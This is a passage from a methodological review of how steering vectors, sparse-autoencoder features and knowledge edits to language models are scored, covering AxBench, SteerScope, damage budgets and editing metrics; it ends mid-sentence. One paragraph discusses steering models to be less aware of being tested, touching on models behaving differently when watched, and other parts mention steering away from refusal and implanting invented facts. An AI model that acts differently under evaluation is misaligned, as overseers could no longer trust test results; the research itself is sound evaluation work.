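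Weak steering doesn't seem to explain the result. The strongest vectors in the main test were at most half as long as the activation difference they came from, but even at twice the length of that difference, the pairs reached at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting achieved. At that length, vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone reached 1/12 in all three models, so the test can be passed. The scoring is a weaker point, because although a second model put the vectors in the same classes, its Kantian scores had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.34 with those of the first.

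Luo and colleagues used a related check to distinguish correcting a user from merely opposing one. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They steered two models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and scored each in two ways. The score for correcting the mistaken user, which a study of sycophancy would normally report, rose in all four cases. In three of them, however, the model did worse when the user was right, so it had probably just become more contrary. Only Qwen passed the check, and only under one scoring method. But when people rated the models' free text, Qwen corrected users hardly more often than before, and DeepSeek passed.

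### Does the cause matter?

A user could reply that a higher score is welcome whatever the reason. This is a fair point if the test has the same mix of inputs as real use. In the experiment by Yuan and Vlachos, the unsteered model gets 99.6% of entailments right and no contradictions, while the steered one gets 40.4% of entailments and all contradictions. If contradictions make up a share s of the inputs, steering gives more right answers when

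s + 0.404(1 − s) > 0.996(1 − s)

which holds when s is above about 37%. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would rise from about 50% to 70%, and the user wouldn't need to know why. In their full test, where contradictions made up 30% of the pairs, steering every input would have lowered it.

The user needs to know the cause of the gain if the inputs might change. A push towards one answer becomes harmful when that answer becomes rarer, or, if the push is towards the letter C, when C stands for something else. Knowing the cause can also save effort. If adding a constant to one logit works as well as a steering vector, the constant is easier to apply and adjust.

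Sometimes the unintended cause is harmless. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 0% on a test about family relationships because it rambled and almost never gave an answer the scoring program could read. With steering, it scored 100%. The steering vector may have got the model to state answers it could already work out. This seems more likely than Yuan and Vlachos's conclusion that the vector forced out a label that happened to be right, because always giving the same label would score 50% on that test, and the steered model gave a mixture of labels. Getting the model to state its answers is an improvement for users, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

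The cause matters most when researchers offer the result as evidence about a model's internals. Someone who saw only the 100% accuracy and the lack of side effects might have concluded that the vector had repaired the part of the model that recognises contradictions. The same risk exists in safety testing, where researchers have steered models to be less aware of being tested, to see how they would behave in real use. Xu and Sun warn that such a vector could work through something it shares with related dispositions. If it also made the model less cautious in general, for example, the researchers would be measuring behaviour that real users might never see. They might detect this by comparing the vector with one for general carelessness, built in the same way, but not by comparing it with random vectors.

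## How should a gain be weighed against damage elsewhere?

Even a vector that promotes exactly the intended behaviour usually disturbs something else, and applying it more strongly tends to increase both the gain and the damage. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much damage the gain is worth. They can combine the two into a single score, or set a limit on the damage and look for the largest gain within it.

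### Merging three ratings into one

*AxBench* (2025) takes the first approach. It tests ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question. An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I) and whether the language is fluent (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

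score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, however good the other two are. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some examples from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google:

| Steered towards | Request | Answer | C | I | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then advice to drink responsibly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
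| Posters | A review of a symphony concert | A review full of posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Tips for greener holidays | Fairly ordinary tips | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Lowering one rating from 2 to 1 reduces the score by at most 0.5, but lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the score by at least 1. The average score over many answers therefore depends mostly on what share of them have no zero ratings. If the average is m, that share is between m/2 and m.

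The last two rows show a weakness of this rule. Both score 0, although the holiday tips were still of some use to the person who asked and the guide to Beijing was useless. A vector too weak to do anything gets the same score as one that turns every answer into gibberish.

It also matters whether the evaluator merges the ratings before or after averaging over the answers. Here are two invented vectors, with ratings in the order C, I, F:

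| | Half of the answers | The other half | Average, then merge | Merge, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Vector B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Vector A never produces an answer that both mentions the concept and follows the instruction, but it wins if the evaluator averages each score across answers before combining the scores. *AxBench* combines the scores for each answer first, so vector B would win. That order makes more sense here because a user reads one answer at a time.

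### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it without labels and hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as baseball. They can steer the model by turning a feature up. *AxBench* found that simple baselines worked better than this, including prompting, which here means telling the model to mention the concept.

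These are scores from the public leaderboard of *AxBench*, for Gemma 2 9B steered at two different layers. (Prompting doesn't involve a layer.)

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned steering direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Sparse autoencoder, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, the idea behind CAA | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original features | 0.191 | 0.140 |

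At layer 20, the original features' score of 0.191 implies that at least 81% of their answers had a zero somewhere, compared with at most 46% for prompting.

The filtered features come from Arad and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right features. Their scores are about three times the original ones. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen went further and came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but they still scored below prompting. Their experiment differs from the original in several ways, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

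The first difference is how they chose the features. *AxBench* took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic. They looked for features that were active throughout posts with a particular tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. Then they discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

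This also changed the concepts. *AxBench* starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method promotes them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Their concepts were probably easier too, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the originals. Instead of retraining LoRA on the new concepts, they compared their features with the LoRA score *AxBench* reported for the old ones. LoRA might well have scored higher on the new concepts too, so "close to fine-tuning" is probably too generous.

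The third difference, how the steering strength was tuned, is smaller than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Both papers chose a separate strength for each feature or concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one strength for all features. *AxBench* used five instructions to select each strength and five others to test it. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per feature and repeatedly split them into parts for selection and testing, which makes the choice less noisy.

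Their control also makes better tuning an unlikely explanation. They tested 100 random features with the Neuronpedia descriptions and got roughly the same low scores as *AxBench*. If better tuning were the main cause, these scores should have risen too. They also compared their selected features with random ones, using the Neuronpedia descriptions for both, and the selected features still steered better. So the choice of feature seems to matter even without the new labels.

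The evidence shows that some features steer Gemma well and that labelled data helps to find them, but not that a developer who needs a particular concept will find a good feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, for reasons that remain unclear. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

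### How far do AI judges agree with people?

All of these scores depend on a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which can make mistakes. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, five people each rated 30 steered answers to check the judge in *AxBench*. The judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings (0.58) about as closely as different people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which isn't very well. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ratings. Random mistakes matter little when researchers average thousands of answers, but a bias for or against one method would remain. The 30 answers came from six methods, and about five answers per method is far too few to detect such a bias. A correlation also can't show whether the judge is consistently too harsh. In a small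 trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, though the trial didn't clearly show a bias.

They also found answers the judge had plainly misread. In one example, which used a feature for cavalry, the prompt asked the model to rewrite "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguously, and the model began by explaining what it means for a horse to be ready to eat. The judge gave this answer 0 for the concept, but a rating of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1.

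When ratings are combined with a harmonic mean, a judge's mistake on one of them can sharply lower the overall score and change which method wins. Suppose one vector makes a model allude to the concept in otherwise good answers, which earns 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two ratings. Another vector makes the model name the concept clumsily, which earns 2 for the concept and 1 on each of the others. The first vector wins by 1.5 to 1.2. A stricter judge who doesn't count allusions would give the first vector 0 for the concept, which would make its overall score 0, and the second vector would win.

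The judge's instructions in *AxBench* describe the scale but include no rated examples, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest adding some. A second judge would also help, because a different judge may give a different result. For instance, the two AI judges in Xu and Sun's experiment agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning.

### Setting a limit on the damage

Raj keeps the scores separate. In his protocol, published in November 2026, he looks for the strongest change in behaviour that keeps the loss of ability within a set limit. He measures that loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues).

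For each behaviour, he first chooses the layer where steering has the largest effect, without looking at the benchmarks. At that layer he tries strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each strength α and benchmark k, he calculates the change in accuracy and L_k(α), the lower confidence bound for that change. With a budget of ε, he then picks the strength with the largest gain in the intended direction among those that satisfy

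L_k(α) ≥ −ε for all three benchmarks

The bound matters because the measured loss could be small by luck. If accuracy falls by 1 point and the bound is −2.5, the setting passes with a budget of 3 points but fails with a budget of 2. A strength of zero always counts as acceptable, so the outcome can be no steering.

Raj then freezes the setting and tests it on new questions. It survives if the lower bound for the behavioural gain is above zero and all three benchmarks are again within the budget. If it fails, he doesn't choose another. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) give 56 combinations:

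| Loss allowed | Steered | Survived | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports survival among the combinations he steered, which rises from 37.5% with a 1-point budget to 72.7% with a 3-point budget. The last column is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the procedure delivers a usable vector, and it shows a steeper rise.

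With the 1-point budget, the gain in behaviour held up in 23 of 24 cases, but only 9 stayed within the budget on new questions. The other 15 could have failed without serious damage from steering. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with as many gains as losses. The standard error is √75/1,500, or 0.58 points, so a 95% interval extends 1.1 points either way. The lower bound is then −1.1, and the vector fails even though accuracy didn't change. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 7,700 questions. Raj acknowledges that conservative bounds may partly explain why so few cases stayed within the budget.

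Choosing the strength by its results makes failure on new questions even more likely. The procedure picks the strength with the largest gain that stays within the budget, and that strength has often only just passed, perhaps by luck. Freezing the setting before the final test exposes this problem. A developer who skipped that step would have reported 24 successes out of 24.

The test of behaviour is much more lenient than the test of ability. A gain in behaviour only has to be distinguishable from zero, so a setting could pass with a gain of 2 points and a loss of nearly 3 in ability. Requiring a minimum worthwhile gain would fix this.

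### Damage that the limit doesn't cover

A budget limits damage only on the tasks the developer measures. Raj tested the settings he had chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks he had not used to choose them. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) rose by 6.6%, and by more where the steering was stronger.

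The GSM8K result is noisy because he used only 64 problems, and the loss was clearly distinguishable from chance in 14 of the 56 combinations. Still, an average loss of 10 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model within its 3-point budget is nearly undamaged. One likely reason is that steering has to leave only one decision intact for a multiple-choice question, while a written solution to a word problem involves many steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

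Steering failed in other ways when the models wrote longer, free-form text. Steering towards refusal didn't make them refuse more, and steering away from hallucination didn't make them hallucinate less. In 12 sets of answers, the model never stopped writing. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when he steered it away from refusal and five when he steered it towards hallucination. These settings had also passed the 3-point budget when he chose them.

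Broader test suites reduce the risk of missing such damage. FaithSteer-Bench, which Ding, Hu and colleagues published in March 2026, tests each method at one calibrated strength. It checks whether the method controls the behaviour, whether the model keeps its abilities, and whether both hold up when conditions change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* notes that the benchmark doesn't cover language quality or safety, and that a single strength gives an incomplete picture. Testing at one strength suits a decision about whether to release a particular version, but it is less suitable for comparing methods, since a method may look worse only because its strength was set higher.

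*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced the SteerScope suite in October 2026. SteerScope varies the steering strength and plots how the damage grows with the effect. It compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Its eleven measures of damage include knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. To combine them, it rescales each change by the range of its metric and takes the unweighted average.

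None of the activation steering methods put more of the concept into answers than prompting without also doing more damage. This includes A-PSR, a learned method that adjusts its push for each token and beats prompting on the *AxBench* score. Counting more side effects removed A-PSR's clear lead, but it didn't show that prompting is better, since A-PSR still adds more of the concept while doing more damage. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 out of 2 and made the eleven measures worse by 12% of their range on average.

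The result doesn't depend much on giving every measure equal weight. The researchers tried a million random weightings and checked whether any competing setting offered both more of the concept and less damage than prompting. In more than 99.8% of weightings, none did. When they drew weightings concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

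A plain average, however, can hide severe damage to one score. If a vector made a model go from refusing every harmful request to complying with all of them, and changed nothing else, the average damage would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is less than A-PSR's 0.12. Improvements can also hide damage because they count as negative damage, and some weak vectors did improve individual scores. Methods also ranked differently on different measures. For example, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings by most other measures.

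### A different language or a different prompt

Side effects also depend on the inputs. SteerScope includes the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some results for the smaller Gemma model, as changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scales. The first number in each cell is for English, and the second is the average for the other languages.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
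|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The difference in means promotes the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but it damages relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A developer who tested the concept in several languages but the side effects only in English would miss the extra damage.

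The first two rows show how much the prompting baseline depends on its wording. For the tailored prompt, another language model writes separate instructions for each concept. The fixed prompt uses the same sentence for every concept and tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. Twelve methods, counting prompting as one, had a large enough effect in English to be listed. Prompting ranks sixth among them by concept gained with the tailored prompt and ninth with the fixed one.

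This may help explain a disagreement about HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept. On the *AxBench* leaderboard, it narrowly beats prompting for the same model and layer, by 0.742 to 0.731. In SteerScope, the tailored prompt beats it on all three ratings. The two tests used the same judge model and scale, but SteerScope used a newer model to write the prompts and training examples, and one steering strength for all concepts. Any of these changes could have reversed the order.

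### What is a point of damage worth?

Each rule implies a trade-off between gains and losses. The harmonic mean treats an answer as worthless if it lacks the concept, relevance or fluency. This suits a comparison of methods for making a model talk about something, but not a product in which an ordinary answer without the concept would do no harm. A plain average like SteerScope's treats losing a tenth of the range as equally bad on every measure. Few developers would accept that equal weighting for fluency and compliance with harmful requests.

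A limit treats all damage below it as free and all damage above it as unacceptable. Suppose a developer has three settings to choose from:

| Setting | Gain in behaviour (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 12 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 20 | 4 |

If the limit on lost accuracy is 3 points, the developer will choose the medium setting, which gains only 2 points of behaviour over the weak one and loses 2 more points of accuracy. The developer could instead count each point of lost accuracy as much as k points of behaviour, so that the net benefit is the gain minus k times the loss. The strong setting is then best if k is below about 2.9 and the weak one if k is higher, so the medium setting is never best.

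The limit still makes sense if losing more than 3 points would be unacceptable, perhaps because the model would no longer meet a customer's requirements. If the harm instead grows gradually with the loss, the developer should roughly estimate how many points of behaviour a point of accuracy is worth, and check whether the choice changes within a plausible range. In this example, someone who thinks it is worth between 4 and 10 doesn't need a more precise estimate, because the weak setting is better across that whole range.

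A developer could also combine the two approaches by setting strict limits on a few serious harms, such as compliance with dangerous requests, and weighing milder side effects against the gain. Publishing the gain and each kind of damage at every strength would let other people apply their own limits and exchange rates, which they can't do with a single merged score.

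## When does an edit to a model's knowledge count as successful?

Researchers who edit facts in language models broadly agree on which gains and side effects to report, but the usual tests of both can be badly misleading. For example, an edit to a model's weights might make it answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked who Grete Stern was married to. The edit is reliable if the model gives this answer to the question used for the edit. It generalizes if the model also gives it when the question is rephrased, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" It has good locality, or specificity, if answers to unrelated questions don't change. Some evaluators also test portability, which is whether the model can reason from the new fact, for instance to say where Stern's husband was born.

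### A test that supplies the answer

Many editing papers measured reliability with teacher forcing. The test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at every step, so the model's own mistakes can't spread. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the example of an edit that should move a man named Watts Humphrey from Illinois Institute of Technology to Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit fails completely, and treat each word as one token:

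| Words the test supplies after the question | Model's next word | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Illinois | Massachusetts |
| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology |

The model gets three of four words right, so the failed edit scores 75%. On its own, the model would have written "Illinois Institute of Technology".

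In one test with teacher forcing, a model's score hardly depended on whether it knew the fact. Liu and colleagues gave an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct factual questions from ZsRE, a common editing dataset. The model got 40.6% of the answer tokens right when its own answer agreed with the dataset's, and 37.6% when it didn't.

### The same edits under a realistic test

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could answer ordinary questions. They built a set of 19,249 questions, QAEdit, from three question-answering datasets and tried six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used only questions the model had got wrong and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. They tested locality separately to catch losses.

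After editing, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 38.5% of its questions correctly, averaged over the six methods. The average over all three models was 38.9%, compared with 95.6% when Yang and colleagues scored edits in the usual way. With realistic scoring, the average also fell from about 96% to 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact, another common editing dataset, so harder questions don't explain the gap.

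It also changed which methods looked best. These are the reliability scores for Llama 2 7B Chat on ZsRE:

| Method | How it makes the edit | Customary test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes selected weights | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| WISE | Adds a side memory for edited facts | 0.999 | 0.139 |
| GRACE | Keeps a list of corrections outside the weights | 0.986 | 0.033 |
| MEND | Uses a second network to predict the weight change | 0.967 | 0.288 |
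| ROME | Overwrites one fact in one layer | 0.964 | 0.741 |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to several layers and many facts | 0.950 | 0.685 |

ROME and MEMIT rank last in the customary test but first in the realistic one. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods change order between the two tests. A developer who relied on the customary test would choose GRACE, which scores two points higher than ROME there, even though ROME gave more than twenty times as many correct answers as GRACE in the realistic test.

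### What caused the drop?

Unlike the usual test, the realistic test puts a short instruction before the question, has the model continue from its own words, and uses an AI judge to mark the whole answer right or wrong. It also lets the answer run until the model ends it, whereas the usual test cuts it off at the length of the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues varied these features for five of the methods on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results fit together into a sequence in which each row makes one more change (all figures are percentages):

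| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Stop supplying the correct words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Use a judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

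It would be tempting to read off how much of the drop each change caused, but the answer depends on the order. Yang and colleagues also ran the tests without the instruction, so we can compare adding it first with adding it last. These are the changes in the mean, in percentage points:

| Change to the test | Instruction added first | Instruction added last |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | −16.6 | +4.7 |
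| Stop supplying the correct words | −19.2 | −4.0 |
| Use a judge instead of matching tokens | −6.8 | −2.5 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | −20.0 | −60.9 |

Without an instruction, the edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing, so most of the drop appears when the test no longer cuts off their output. The instruction helped them stop. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and the fixed answer length. The evidence that the fixed length contributes is strong whichever of the two is changed first, but teacher forcing mattered much less when the test repeated the exact wording of the edit.

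GRACE is a special case, because the instruction alone cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%. GRACE looks up corrections by the model's internal state, so a slightly different prompt probably fails to trigger the right one.

The realistic score may also understate how often the model learned the fact. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as incorrect, so "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" fails as the name of the first Nobel laureate in physics, even though a program could easily remove the repetition. Other continuations are wrong, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Someone deciding whether to release the edited model should count both kinds of output as failures, but a researcher studying whether the edit stored the fact should count only the second kind.

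### How much did the edit add?

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct and also scored the unedited model. One method it used, AlphaEdit, is a successor to MEMIT that restricts weight changes to directions meant to leave other knowledge intact. RLEdit and UltraEdit are newer alternatives.

| | Teacher forcing | Exact match in the model's own text | AI judge |
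|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

Teacher forcing overstates AlphaEdit's accuracy but not its gain over the unedited model, which is 50 points with teacher forcing, 60 with exact matching and 50 with the judge. RLEdit gains 48 points with teacher forcing and 54 with exact matching, but only 25 with the judge. Gu and colleagues distrust the judge because it grades outputs of up to 512 tokens, when the right answer usually has fewer than five.

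### A thousand edits in a row

A company that keeps a model up to date would make many edits to the same copy. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, average reliability in the realistic test fell to 9.3%. FT-M, which averaged 40.5%, raised that figure considerably. The paper's table gives an average of only about 3% for the other five methods, although its text describes 9.3% as the average without FT-M. GRACE kept every unrelated answer intact but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. An unedited model would do almost as well on both measures, so a locality score means little on its own.

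Some of the same researchers later found that much of the failure came from the training procedure (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*). Fine-tuning methods such as FT-M had trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. After the researchers edited 1,000 facts this way, in five groups, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

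Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training, raised FT-M's reliability on ZsRE from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. These scores are based on text the model generated without teacher forcing. The researchers then chose better layers to train and updated the weights on several facts at a time. With this version, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 99.8% of the new answers after 100,000 edits, but succeeded on only 57.6% of rephrased questions. Its average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that fine-tuning with two small changes could match specialised editing methods on large numbers of edits.

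The collapse after 1,000 edits is therefore a fault of particular methods, not a general limit on changing facts in the weights. But the fine-tuning experiment tested something slightly different, because the model was trained on all the facts together. To add a new fact later, a developer has to put it in the collection and train again, which the researchers think takes little enough compute to be practical. Their main tests also measured damage to general abilities, not whether closely related facts had changed.

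### Did the other facts stay the same?

The usual locality test asks the edited model unrelated questions and compares its answers with reference answers from the dataset. This assumes that the model agreed with those references before the edit. Liu and colleagues checked this on 2,000 locality questions each from ZsRE and CounterFact, and the unedited Llama 3 agreed with only about 33% of the ZsRE references and 51% of the CounterFact ones. On the other questions, a wrong answer after the edit isn't evidence of damage, and a right answer would mean that the model's answer had changed. Requiring an exact match doesn't help, because even when the model agreed with a ZsRE reference, it used the same words only 0.5% of the time.

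They propose comparing the edited model with its former self. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i comes right after the question before the edit, and qᵢ the same probability after it. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens the original favoured. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) had already used a similar metric after finding that the CounterFact benchmark missed damage from ROME and MEMIT. Liu and colleagues add a simpler measure, the share of the k most likely tokens that remain in the top k after the edit.

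To compare the measures, they varied a setting in MEMIT that penalises changes to unrelated knowledge. These are the results after 2,000 ZsRE edits:

| Penalty | KL divergence | Likeliest token unchanged | Teacher-forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (unedited model) | 0 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.046 | 82.6% | 39.4% |
| 150,000 | 0.448 | 56.0% | 42.2% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 0.659 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
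| 1,500 | 0.761 | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| 150 | 1.032 | 29.4% | 42.9% |

With the usual setting, editing changed the model's most likely first token on more than half of the unrelated questions. Yet on the standard measure of preserved knowledge, every edited version scored higher than the unedited model, which makes no sense because the unedited model had lost nothing.

KL divergence detects these changes but can't tell whether they are harmful. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the unedited model starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.90, "The" with 0.05 and "Rome" with 0.05. One edit swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "The", so the model now usually says "The capital of France is Paris". Another swaps "Paris" and "Rome". The KL divergence is the same for both:

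0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) = 2.46

Changes like the harmless swap may explain part of the table. At the usual setting, the share of answers that exactly matched the ZsRE reference rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The edits probably taught the model to answer more briefly, in the style of the dataset, which would change the first token even where the model still had the knowledge. KL divergence at the first token can also miss real damage, such as a change from "New York" to "New Jersey", because both start with "New".

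The steady rise in KL divergence as the penalty falls is weaker support than it looks. The penalty limits changes inside the model, so lowering it should increase any measure of how much the output changed, whether or not the model lost knowledge. Ranking ten editing methods on both datasets gives better evidence. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 when based on KL divergence and 0.28 when based on exact match (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

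When deciding whether to release a model, it would be better to compare the meaning of whole answers before and after the edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines locality as giving the same answer as the unedited model. The unedited model should therefore score 100%, but the paper reports 15.5% for one unedited model, so the scores apparently measure agreement with reference answers instead. If so, AlphaEdit's locality of 8.0% on the same model means that about half of the matching answers were lost, not 92% of the model's knowledge.

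### Does the model accept the new fact?

A model can give the new answer without treating it as true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, taught models, for example, that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. They then prompted the models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". These are the shares of prompts that MEMIT's edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct completed with the new answer:

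| Dataset | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The paper concludes that editing relies on shortcuts, linking a name to an answer regardless of what the words between them mean. The first three rows support this, but the fourth is hard to reconcile with the claim that all methods collapse on all datasets. The main results also don't include the unedited model for comparison. That model may sometimes have written "not English" too, since it is true of Darrieux in reality and a natural way to finish the sentence.

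In a second test, edited models had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. MEMIT's success on CounterFact in Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93.4% to 37.3%. Since the right answer was "true" for every edited fact, this score also depends on how likely the model is to call any statement true.

Gu and colleagues had models choose between the old answer and the new one. The unedited model picked the new answer 33.7% of the time. AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4%, about the same as its exact-match score of 78.0%. RLEdit raised it only to 41.9%, although 72.5% of its written answers had been right. Gu and colleagues call this gap "surface compliance" and infer that the edit left the model's underlying memory unchanged. I think that inference goes too far, because listing the old answer as an option could bring it back, and unedited models also often write one answer and choose another. The test does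 show that RLEdit's edits are fragile, which matters if users are likely to mention the old fact.

An edit can also spread too far. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied a method that fine-tunes models on invented documents about a new fact. Unless the researchers took extra steps in preparing the documents, the models tended to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions. A reliability test would not detect this, nor would a locality test that only checked whether the response contained the right answer.

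Papers increasingly report scores both with and without teacher forcing. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the MQuAKE dataset. AlphaEdit's reliability was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without it, while their method, GLIME, scored 93.7% and 83.0%. But on questions that required reasoning from the new facts, AlphaEdit got only 7.9% right and GLIME 18.4%. GLIME would be a clear improvement for a chatbot that answers simple factual questions, but it would not be nearly good enough for one that has to draw conclusions from the new facts.

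The model's weights may also be the wrong place to store new facts. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with SCR, a retrieval method that keeps new facts in an external memory and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. After successive edits to a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, SCR gave the new answer 90% of the time, and AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, did so 46% of the time. On questions that required applying the new facts, SCR scored 45% and AlphaEdit 8%. SCR makes each answer slower, so weight editing could still be worthwhile where speed matters. But a developer who only wants correct answers should compare an edited model with retrieval rather than with the unedited model, which is easy to beat on facts it never knew.

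## Does reinforcement learning improve reasoning or only reliability?

Reinforcement learning can more than double a small model's score on a mathematics test, yet the original model may solve more of the same problems if it gets enough attempts. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether the trained models reason better or only solve more reliably the problems the original could already solve, and much of the argument is about which metric to use.

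The training in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the right ones likelier. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the size of the push for each answer is

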